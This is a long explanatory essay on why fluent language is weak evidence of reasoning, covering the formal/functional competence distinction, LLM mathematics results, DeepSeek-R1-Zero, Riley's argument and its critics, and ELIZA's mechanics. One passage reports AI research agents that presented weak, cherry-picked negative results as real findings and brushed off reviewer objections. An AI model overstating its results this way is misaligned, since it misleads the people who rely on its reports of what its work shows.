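# Inferring intelligence from fluent language, and the mirror-image error

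## The two errors and the distinctions behind them

People often judge how well someone thinks by how well that person speaks or writes. With computer programs, this habit can lead to two opposite errors. The fluency error is to conclude from fluent language alone that its producer reasons well. The mirror error is to conclude that a system has not mastered language because it fails at reasoning. Both are common in discussions of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the fluency error goes back at least to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s.

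A 2022 article in The Conversation by the language researchers Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova shows how the fluency error arises. They gave GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, the opening words "Peanut butter and pineapples", and it continued that the two were a great combination whose flavors complement each other. If a person said this, it would be fair evidence that they had tasted the two together and formed an opinion. The researchers then tried "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because". GPT-3 continued just as fluently, but absurdly, that both have a nutty flavor and that the creaminess of the peanut butter helps to offset the texture of the feather. Shortly before the article appeared, a Google engineer had claimed that LaMDA, one of Google's LLMs, had a sense of self, because it could produce eloquent text about its feelings. Sentience is a larger claim than good reasoning,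 but the evidence offered for it was also fluent text.

LLMs of about 2023 were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls. A typical reply was two. Someone who concludes from this that the program has no real command of English has made the mirror error, because the sentence "There are two r's in strawberry" is grammatical English even though it is false.

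The usual formulation of the pair comes from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, a review by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. They call the fluency error "good at language -> good at thought" and the mirror error, which they describe as its contrapositive, "bad at thought -> bad at language". They explain that until recently almost every sentence a person heard came from another person and drew on that person's knowledge, reasoning and goals, so it made sense to treat language as evidence of the speaker's thinking. Alan Turing relied on the same link in 1950, when he proposed to test machine intelligence through conversation. LLMs produce sentences without the human history that made this inference reliable.

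For the mirror-image error, Mahowald and colleagues have in mind critics who point to LLMs' inconsistent world knowledge or weak common sense and infer that LLMs are not good models of human language. That conclusion can mean that the system handles language badly, or that scientists can learn nothing from it about how people handle language, however well it does so itself. Noam Chomsky took roughly the second view in a 2019 interview, when he compared deep learning to a bulldozer, useful but uninformative about human language. A person can hold Chomsky's view without making the mirror-image error, which concerns only what the system itself has mastered.

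### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues think both errors come from treating language and thought as one thing, and they propose splitting linguistic ability in two. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. An English speaker who has it knows that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not. She also knows to use a plural verb with a plural subject, even when a singular noun comes right before the verb, as in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", or when six words separate subject and verb, as in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table". Formal competence also includes a language's oddities. English does not allow *a* before a plural noun, so "a days" is wrong, but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine because an adjective and a numeral come in between.

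Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it depends on capacities that aren't specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues discuss formal reasoning (logic, mathematics, solving new problems), knowledge of the world, social reasoning, and what they call situation modelling, or keeping track of people, objects and events as a story or conversation goes on. They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, the single word "Water!". A thirsty person in a desert might say it, or a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream, or a diner growing impatient with a waiter. The dictionary meaning is the same each time, so a listener has to know something about the circumstances and about people to work out what the speaker wants.

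Meaning therefore falls on both sides of the line. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way these combine in a sentence, as formal competence, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. One English construction shows how narrow the gap can be. The LLMs they reviewed were sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble with the inference it licenses: given that the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too. (Their use of "competence" also departs from the older one in linguistics, where it contrasts with performance. They set that contrast aside because the two are often hard to separate, in people as in models.)

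They draw the line here because of evidence from the human brain. Brain imaging has identified a network of areas, typically in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work through computer code. Evidence from patients also supports the distinction. People with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, may keep only a small set of words and still be able to play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia show the opposite pattern. They go on speaking but struggle with facts such as the usual color of a pumpkin, even when the test uses pictures.

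This evidence is about people, so it leaves open whether language and reasoning are separate inside an LLM. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, explain why this is hard to test. A researcher can test a person with aphasia on tasks that need no words, such as composing music. The reasoning tests that researchers had given to LLMs used text for both questions and answers, so they confounded language and thought. A right answer might reflect verbal relations between question and answer that no human would rely on. This is a good objection to confident statements about an LLM's inner workings. It is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, which van Dijk and colleagues accept as useful whatever its basis in the brain. Making a verb agree with its subject and drawing a valid inference are different tasks, and a system can succeed at one and fail at the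 other whether or not separate mechanisms handle them.

### How text prediction produces fluent language

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The trained model writes by producing one token that fits the text so far, adding it to the text, and repeating.

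This kind of prediction is older than LLMs. N-gram models, which date back to the 1950s, counted how often short sequences of words occurred. Those counts can show that "peanut butter and jelly" is more likely than "peanut butter and pineapples", but they don't help in choosing between *is* and *are* after "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet". A model that predicts the right verb there, and in many other sentences that weren't in its training data, must have learned something about which noun the verb agrees with. Grammar shapes nearly every sentence in the training text, so a model that doesn't account for it predicts badly nearly everywhere, and training strongly corrects those errors.

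Predicting text does not train a model for truth as steadily as it does for grammar. Mahowald and colleagues point out that prediction rewards a plausible continuation whether or not the resulting claim is correct, so they find it unsurprising that LLMs generate false statements. Still, a model can learn much besides grammar from prediction. People have written down much of what they know and some of how they reason, and a model that absorbs these patterns will often predict better. Mahowald and colleagues say they do not consider functional competence out of reach for systems that learn from language.

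After training a model to predict words, developers usually train it further, for instance on human judgments of which of two answers is better, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics suits the second method well because, according to Mint, answers are right or wrong and models can learn from their mistakes. Mahowald and colleagues observe that formal competence appears in many models that have only learned to predict words, whereas functional skills often depend on the additional training. Two models may therefore write equally good English but differ greatly in what else their developers have trained them to do.

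### What "fluent" can mean

The word "fluent" covers several properties that can occur separately, including correct grammar and coherence over a longer text, where each sentence connects intelligibly with the last. Mahowald and colleagues compare how successive systems completed "The meaning of life is". An early neural network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then produced ungrammatical strings of words. Eight years later, OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, but the meaning of some is unclear. Only GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote passages that were both grammatical and coherent throughout.

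Polished style, meaning word choice, even tone and professional finish, is distinct from grammar and coherence. A text can be grammatical and coherent but clumsy, or polished but rambling. Ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, depends on the reader as well as the text, because it varies with what the reader already knows.

A case from September 2026 shows why the last of these needs separate treatment. OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very difficult to learn anything from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. If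 they are right about the proof, it contains very advanced reasoning in a form that even experts struggled to read, which is the reverse of the feathers example.

For both errors, fluent language means language that is grammatical, coherent and smooth, whether or not its content is true or well reasoned. Making a text easier to read does not necessarily make it more grammatical, so the results of experiments that do this may not apply to fluency in this sense.

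### From the verdict of 2024 to the state of 2026

Mahowald and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LLMs' formal competence in English was near the human level while their functional competence remained patchy. They noted that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones, and that GPT-4 failed similarly with larger numbers. They also described a dispute over whether LLMs could work out what other people believe. One researcher reported that they could, but when another added simple controls, such as telling the character in the story where the hidden object was, scores fell below chance. More training data had improved grammar dramatically but reasoning much less consistently, and Mahowald and colleagues expected that a system with full command of language would need separate mechanisms for the two.

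That verdict no longer describes what the best systems can do in mathematics. Tier 4 is the research-level part of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new model on a revised version of the tier. Days later, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

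Some caution is warranted because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI checked whether this access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro and found no sign that it had. The model solved 55% of the problems Epoch had kept back and 25% of those OpenAI could access. The check does not cover Astra, but it makes leaked answers a less likely explanation of the general rise.

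Problems that nobody has solved give a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, allowed each AI system $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved about two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Larger efforts have since done better. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An unreleased model produced them while working on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts.

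Outside mathematics, results are more mixed, and the best evidence of weakness comes from research that can't be checked against a set answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to agents, LLMs that can run programs and search the web. Each agent ran on Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

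The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to those of the human authors. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers objected, they mostly added caveats and carried on, and both left more than half of the model budget unspent. The graders complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. They also found the writing dense and unclear, so these papers would not have misled a reader who judged them by polish. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. A repeat of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but neither model is as recent as Astra.

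Someone who reads a fluent answer from an LLM in 2026 and concludes that the system reasons well may therefore be right, at least about mathematics, but inferring this from the fluency is still an error. Mahowald and colleagues found that formal competence had already plateaued at a high level in the models of their time, yet some of those models made mistakes in sums that children can do. Astra's successors in mathematics and the model that praised peanut butter and feathers can all write a correct English sentence, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which of them produced it. The remaining question is how much a reader can infer about a system from its fluency, and under what conditions.

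## Why both errors rest on one premise

The fluency error and the mirror error lead to opposite conclusions about LLMs, but both follow from the premise that whatever is good at language is good at thought.

Both errors rest on the premise that if a system is good at language, it is good at thought. In the fluency error, people reason that GPT-3 is good at language, so it is good at thought. In the mirror error, they reason that GPT-3 is not good at thought, so it is not good at language. This second inference uses the premise's contrapositive. The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not B, then not A", and the two are always true or false together, because only a case of A without B can refute either of them. For example, only a dog that was not a mammal could refute "every dog is a mammal" or "whatever is not a mammal is not a dog", and it would refute both.

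As strict rules, the two inferences are either both valid or both invalid. An enthusiast may be certain that a chatbot reasons because it writes well, and a skeptic may be certain that it has no command of English because it cannot count the letters in a word. Both assume that a system that writes well must also reason well, but they start from different observations. A single system that writes well and reasons badly is a counterexample to both inferences.

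People who judge a halting speaker stupid rely on a different premise, that whatever is good at thought is good at language, which implies that whatever is bad at language is bad at thought. According to the essay *Language Is a Poor Heuristic for Intelligence*, people have for thousands of years taken those who struggle with the usual form of language for simple-minded, and the belief that ChatGPT is intelligent is the inverse of this habit. It is also the inverse in the logical sense, and a statement does not imply its inverse. Someone can believe that all clever people speak well without believing that all eloquent people are clever, or vice versa.

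Many people probably hold both premises without separating them. Different cases refute them, though, so evidence against one may leave the other untouched.

### Testing the premises on cases

| Case | Language | Thought | Premise it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Fluent in short exchanges | None to speak of | "Good at language, so good at thought", if fluent output is enough to count as good at language |
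| GPT-3 | Fluent | Poor at simple sums | "Good at language, so good at thought" |
| Chess engine | None | Excellent, but only at chess | "Good at thought, so good at language", if chess counts as thought |
| Person with global aphasia | Almost none | Often intact in many areas | "Good at thought, so good at language" |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Hard to read, mixes languages | Strong in mathematics | "Good at thought, so good at language", if this means readable output |

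ELIZA is the traditional example of fluent language without thought, but its sentences were grammatical largely because its programmer had written the patterns for them. It is a counterexample to the premise behind the two errors if "good at language" means producing fluent sentences, but not if it means formal linguistic competence, which ELIZA had very little of. GPT-3 is a better counterexample because it could write grammatical sentences that nobody had prepared, and it still failed at three-digit addition.

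Chess engines show ability without language. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* notes that the computer Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when AI still failed badly at tasks such as transcribing speech. People with aphasia are a stronger counterexample to "good at thought, so good at language", since some of them lose nearly all their language and can still reason about cause and effect. A defender of that inference could object that a chess engine does only one narrow thing and isn't thinking, but that objection is harder to make about a person.

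Neither the chess engine nor the person with aphasia counts against "good at language, so good at thought", because neither is good at language. Aphasia shows that thought can survive without much language, but not that language can occur without much thought. This is easy to overlook because writers often cite aphasia as proof that language and thought are separate. The nearest human evidence for language without much thought comes from semantic dementia, in which people keep speaking while they lose knowledge of ordinary things.

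DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how training can improve reasoning without making the text easier to read. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took a model that had learned to predict text, chiefly in English and Chinese, and trained it further on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its working and its answer in the required places. Training then made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

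The size of each adjustment depended on how an attempt compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that all 16 follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the working.

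On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's. But the model's working was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single response. The model may also have seen some of the test questions, since *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek's filters could not catch paraphrases. This is less of a concern for a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training text ended, on which R1-Zero scored 88.1%.

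DeepSeek then produced a more readable successor, DeepSeek-R1, by training on conversational examples, rewarding the model for keeping to one language, and adding rewards based on human preferences. Guo and colleagues report that the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judges answers to open-ended requests, rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. The AIME score barely changed, from 77.9% to 79.8%, and the olympiad score fell from 88.1% to 78.8%. AlpacaEval measures more than readability, but a user who went by the general quality of the two models' answers would have badly misjudged how close they were in mathematics.

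DeepSeek also tested the one-language reward separately on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed under control, the mathematics score was about the same, and the programming score dropped slightly.

R1-Zero therefore shows that a system can reason well without writing readably. It is much weaker evidence that a good reasoner can lack formal linguistic competence, because the model had learned both English and Chinese before the extra training began, and a writer who switches between two languages may know the grammar of both. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects that people have read too much human thinking into the working that such models write out. His objection does not apply to the scores, which depend only on the final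 answers.

### Fluency as evidence rather than proof

Few people would defend either premise as a strict rule. They would say that good language is a useful but fallible sign of good thinking, as dark clouds are a sign of rain. How useful it is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often good reasoners produce fluent language divided by how often poor reasoners do.

To use it, one starts with the odds that a speaker reasons well before hearing any speech, and multiplies them by the ratio:

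odds after hearing fluent speech = odds before × (chance of fluency if the speaker reasons well ÷ chance of fluency if the speaker reasons badly)

All the figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose that among people, 90% of good reasoners and 30% of poor reasoners speak fluently. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. If a listener starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a stranger reasons well, hearing the stranger speak fluently raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Likewise, in a group of 100 good and 100 poor reasoners, 90 good ones and 30 poor ones speak fluently, so 90 of the 120 fluent speakers, or 75%, reason well.

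Suppose that among LLMs, 99% of those that reason well write fluently, but so do 95% of those that reason badly. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so fluency raises a prior of 50% to only about 51%. Good reasoners are fluent even more reliably here than they were among people, but fluency barely helps identify them because most poor reasoners are fluent too. This is because developers train nearly all LLMs on enough text to make them fluent.

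A reader who applies the human ratio to LLMs will therefore be too confident by about 24 percentage points. The reader is relying on a habit that works fairly well on people but hardly at all on LLMs. This describes the fluency error better than a belief in a strict rule does.

Clumsy language can still be informative. In the invented LLM figures, 1% of good reasoners and 5% of poor ones fail to write fluently, so garbled text would lower a 50% prior that a model reasons well to about 17%. But such figures depend on how developers train their models. If many companies released models like R1-Zero, unreadable text would be weaker evidence of poor reasoning.

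The mirror error can also be treated as an inference from evidence, in this case from poor reasoning to poor language. In the same imaginary population, 95% of the LLMs that reason badly write fluently, so this inference would usually be wrong. In practice nobody needs to make it, because they can read the language and judge it directly.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has mastered English grammar, and then reads several hundred of its sentences. They contain long-distance agreement, nested clauses and unusual constructions, nearly all of them correct. If the chance of seeing such text is 0.9 when the system has mastered the grammar and 0.001 when it hasn't, the odds that it has are now 900 to 1, or about 99.9%. Then the system miscounts the letters in a word. Even if that failure is twice as likely in a system that hasn't mastered the grammar, the odds only fall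 to 450 to 1, or about 99.8%. If the critic had seen only the counting failure, the probability would have fallen from 50% to 33%. A reasoning failure can be evidence about a system's grammar when little else is known, but it adds almost nothing after the critic has read the system's sentences. It may be even weaker evidence if the failure has some other cause, such as the way the system receives its input.

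### Whether predicting text requires reasoning

There is a serious case for reading more into an LLM's text. LLMs learn by predicting text, and some text is very hard to predict without reasoning. One example is the number that follows "The sum of 48,317 and 29,566 is". There are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so no model's training text can contain more than a small share of their sums. A model that correctly continues with 77,883, and does equally well on other sums absent from its training text, must be doing something equivalent to addition. Predicting the last line of a proof, or what a deceived character in a story will do next, could require other kinds of reasoning.

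Van Dijk and colleagues give a version of this argument in reply to the claim that LLMs only predict the next word. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan holds that when a user enters "The capital city of the Netherlands is", they are really asking which word is likely to follow, given the statistics of the training text. Van Dijk and colleagues answer that this describes the training task but leaves out what the model builds in order to do it well. Models learn to group words into phrases, so that "of the Netherlands" belongs with "the capital city", and to relate words by meaning, so that the country is connected with Amsterdam.

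Some writers go further and treat prediction of this kind as thinking. Newport's *When it Comes to AI* summarizes a New Yorker essay in which James Somers defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, and finds a resemblance in how LLMs predict tokens. "Compressed" means that a short rule replaces a long list, as the rule for addition replaces billions of separate sums. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus similarly describes the history of science as replacing many scattered observations of stars and planets with a small set of laws. By this standard, a system that predicts well because it has found the laws behind the text has done some of what scientists do.

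Another argument draws on how people recognize minds in general. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined corresponding with a pen-pal for a lifetime without meeting him. Nobody would need to see the pen-pal to conclude that he had a mind, so Harnad thought it arbitrary to refuse the same conclusion about a machine that wrote equally good letters. Grzankowski and colleagues regard conversation as real evidence of a mind, though later findings can overturn it. They limit the claim to undemanding mental states such as knowledge and belief, and urge more caution about consciousness.

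These arguments defeat the view that text can never be evidence of reasoning. Whether they also justify inferring reasoning from fluency depends on what "fluency" means. Harnad's pen-pal impresses his correspondent over many years by answering the questions in the letters, remembering their contents and holding a consistent view of the world. The model that adds five-digit numbers is impressive because 77,883 is the right answer, and 77,893 would have been just as fluent. In both cases the evidence is in the content. In the sense used so far, GPT-3's praise of peanut butter and feathers was fluent, and these arguments don't make it evidence of good reasoning. If "fluent" also means apt, correct and new, then a fluent answer is already partly a well-reasoned one, and the inference is sound but no longer based on language alone.

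Coherence falls between formal and functional competence. A story in which a character dies in the third chapter and stays dead in the ninth is more coherent than one in which she returns without explanation, and writing it requires the writer to model the situation. So coherence over a long text, unlike a correct verb ending, is some evidence of functional competence, though it does not show that the writer can do mathematics or weigh evidence.

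Suppose, again with invented figures, that an LLM that reasons well solves a hard and genuinely new problem 60% of the time, and one that reasons badly solves it 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 30, so a correct solution raises a 50% prior that the LLM reasons well to about 97%, whereas fluent prose raised it to 51%. The problem's novelty matters a great deal. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would suspect the student of cheating or memorizing reused questions. GPT-3 failed a test of this kind, which changed "pineapples" to "feathers".

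In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) answers a commentary in Nature which held that LLMs already have artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they perform well across many fields. He argues that engineers built LLMs to produce the signs people use to recognize thought, so treating those signs as evidence of thought is circular. This explains well why humanlike prose has become a poor sign of thought. The argument is weaker when the evidence is a proof that a computer has checked line by line, since imitating the style of a proof does not make its steps valid. Salvaggio could accept that the proof is valid and still deny that the system is intelligent, because in his view the word "intelligent" suggests a humanlike process behind results that came about by other means. The disagreement would then be about what to call the process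 rather than how well the system solves problems.

### "Language is not thought, so a language model cannot think"

People sometimes answer the fluency error with an inference that goes wrong in another way. In November 2025, The Verge published "Large Language Mistake", an essay by Benjamin Riley, whom Futurism describes as the founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance. The essay argues that the AI industry has confused language with intelligence. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes its main scientific claim, that "human thinking is largely independent of human language", and Riley concludes that better models of language are unlikely ever to match human intelligence. The argument has three premises:

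1. In people, thinking is largely independent of language. Riley cites brain imaging, people with aphasia, and babies, who explore and experiment before they can speak.
2. LLMs are models of language. They find correlations between tokens in a vast quantity of text and predict which tokens should come next.
3. A model of language, however good, reproduces only what language does for people, which is to communicate thoughts. It does not reproduce the thinking.

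Riley's argument differs from the mirror error, which draws a conclusion about a system's language from its failures in reasoning. Riley grants that LLMs have language and draws a conclusion about their reasoning from the human brain. He also rejects the premise that the fluency error and the mirror error share, that whatever is good at language is good at thought. But rejecting that premise shows only that a system with good language may lack thought, not that it must, just as the fact that many tall people are bad at basketball does not show that all of them are. Riley needs his third premise to show that such a system must lack thought, and the evidence about brains and babies does not support that premise.

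*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, concentrates on this gap. Riley relies on a 2024 article in Nature by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, who argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that it reflects human thought but does not produce it. The reply argues that a reflection must correspond to the thing it reflects, so text must carry some of the structure of the thinking behind it. Even if language and thought use separate networks in the brain, the information in them need not be separate. For example, recording chess moves is a different activity from playing chess, and a person could do it without knowing the game. Yet a careful enough student could learn much about how to play well from the records of a million games alone.

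Mahowald and colleagues make the same point, although their review is one of the main sources for the distinction between language and thought, and Fedorenko is one of its authors. They accept that language models pick up some non-linguistic abilities from text. They consider it an open question how far this can go, and think it depends on how much information text contains and what mechanisms a model has for using it. The neuroscience in Riley's first premise is therefore compatible with LLMs that reason.

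*The Larger Language Mistake* reports Riley's answer to this criticism. He appeals to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle or playing an instrument. Text leaves much of this out, so it is a large but limited record of what people know. The reply to Riley counters that a sufficiently detailed description of cycling lets a reader infer what cycling involves. That is true, but inferring this does not make the reader able to ride. Thorbecke, in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, takes a middle position: a computer cannot dip its toes in the ocean, but LLMs have proved more grounded than their critics expected. Riley's answer is strongest for skills that depend on the body and much weaker for mathematics, where people write down the definitions, rules and proofs.

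The second premise has problems as well. R1-Zero began as a model of text, but DeepSeek then raised its AIME score by rewarding correct answers, whether or not the working resembled anything a person had written. Calling the result "a model of language" leaves out that training. The mathematical results of 2026 make it even harder to argue that such systems cannot do what people do by reasoning. Someone can still say that they do it without thinking, but then that claim can't be used to predict which problems they will fail to solve.

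Riley also argues that great scientific advances come from people dissatisfied with existing ideas, and that an LLM has no reason to be dissatisfied with its training data and can only recombine what people have already said. *The Larger Language Mistake* objects that Einstein also built on earlier work, by Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz, Poincaré and others, and that Riley has not shown creativity to be anything more than recombination and inference. Neither side has much evidence. A proof of an open conjecture is a new result, but it usually stays within the existing framework of its field, so even the best recent proofs do not show that an LLM could replace one framework with another.

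The reply describes an informal experiment in which its author gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a well-known parody of a scientific paper, with every content word replaced by "chicken". Claude inferred from the layout, numbers and diagrams that the original subject was almost certainly image or video compression. The reply presents this as either reasoning that goes beyond language or proof that the form of a text carries more than Riley admits. One conversation is weak evidence for either conclusion. Claude may have seen discussions of the parody in its training text, and the reply offers no independent confirmation that the guess was right.

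In his replies to critics, Riley retreats to the narrower claim that more linguistic data will not be enough to produce all-knowing robots. That claim is compatible with LLMs reasoning well in some fields. His stronger claim has already reached a court. The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition* reports that a Michigan judge cited the essay when imposing sanctions over a filing prepared with ChatGPT, which mentioned real cases but misstated their facts. Anyone who looked up the cases could see that the filing was wrong, so the judge did not need a theory of thought to fault it.

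## ELIZA and the first programs credited with understanding

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known replies imitated a psychotherapist. Writers often cite people's reactions to ELIZA as the first case of the fluency error. Some of those reactions resemble it, but others probably involved no judgment about how well the program reasoned.

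Weizenbaum was interested in such reactions before he wrote ELIZA. In 1962 he published a short magazine article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reprints its opening. The program's strategy was simple, but Weizenbaum wrote that it could "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He borrowed an idea from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, that a machine's behavior seems intelligent to observers until they understand how it works. Weizenbaum concluded, sarcastically, that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is trying to fool people, and he proposed a way to measure success:

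success = share of observers fooled × time before they catch on

This measure doesn't include how well a program plays, and a program that fools half its observers for ten minutes scores the same as one that fools all of them for five.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, which was a list of keywords with rules attached to each. The therapist script was called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, prints a conversation in which the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and the program replies "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". It produced this reply in five steps:

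1. The program scanned the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its list of keywords. It reached the comma without finding one, so it deleted "Well".
2. As it scanned the rest, it swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you".
3. It chose the keyword with the highest rank, in this case "my".
4. It compared the sentence with the decomposition patterns for that keyword. The pattern (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, split the sentence into an empty first part, then "your", then "boyfriend made you come here".
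5. It filled in a reassembly template that belonged to the pattern. The template here was simply "YOUR" followed by the third part.

The ranks mattered when a sentence contained several keywords. Weizenbaum gives the example "I know everybody laughed at me". The word "I" comes first, and a rule for it might produce "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But people who say "everybody" usually have a particular person or event in mind, so he gave that word a higher rank, and the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The reply sounds perceptive because Weizenbaum had noticed this habit of speech and written a rule that exploited it.

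If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark that would suit almost anything, such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had typed earlier. At the end of the published conversation, the user typed only "Bullies", and ELIZA printed a question about whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had no rule for "bullies" and fell back on a stored sentence, but a reader may take the question for a therapist's insight into the relationship. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, points out that every reply except this last one responds only to the sentence just before it, so any other continuity that readers see in the conversation is an illusion.

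None of these steps depended on what the user's words meant. Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in the sentence "I am very unhappy these days" and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule would turn "I am the eldest of four" into "How long have you been the eldest of four?"

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team found an original printout of the program in Weizenbaum's archives and ran it on a simulated version of the 1960s computer. The restored program reproduces the published conversation almost exactly, which shows that the conversation was not invented.

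### Why the therapist role hid the program's ignorance

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient says "I went for a long boat ride" and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. A travel agent who gave the same answer would seem incompetent. DOCTOR imitated therapists of the school of Carl Rogers, who often reflect a patient's statements back, so rearranging the user's words also suited the role.

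Weizenbaum observed that patients credit the therapist with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", all of which the patients themselves contribute to the conversation. This is close to the fluency error, except that the patient relies on the therapist's role as well as his words. Weizenbaum added that people make excuses for odd replies until the excuses become too elaborate or contradict each other, and then may decide that their partner is not as smart as they thought.

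Weizenbaum's instructions to users also helped the program. He told newcomers to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse. So people who confided in ELIZA were partly following his instructions.

In 1967 Weizenbaum described a newer ELIZA that could also calculate. A user told it how to find the areas of a circle and a sphere, gave the radius of a ball as 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether to assume that the ball was a circle, and the user said no. It then asked whether to assume that the ball was a sphere, and when the user said yes, it gave the correct area, about 1,257. When it had no rule for a sentence, it printed "I didn't understand you". Weizenbaum thought programs should reveal their misunderstandings like this, whereas DOCTOR hid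 them to keep the conversation going. The newer script could do more than DOCTOR, but its clumsy questions made it much less convincing in conversation.

### What Weizenbaum reported

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains one sentence about people who took the program for a human. He wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince that ELIZA (with its present script) is not human". He did not say how many subjects there were, what he had told them beforehand, or how long they stayed unconvinced.

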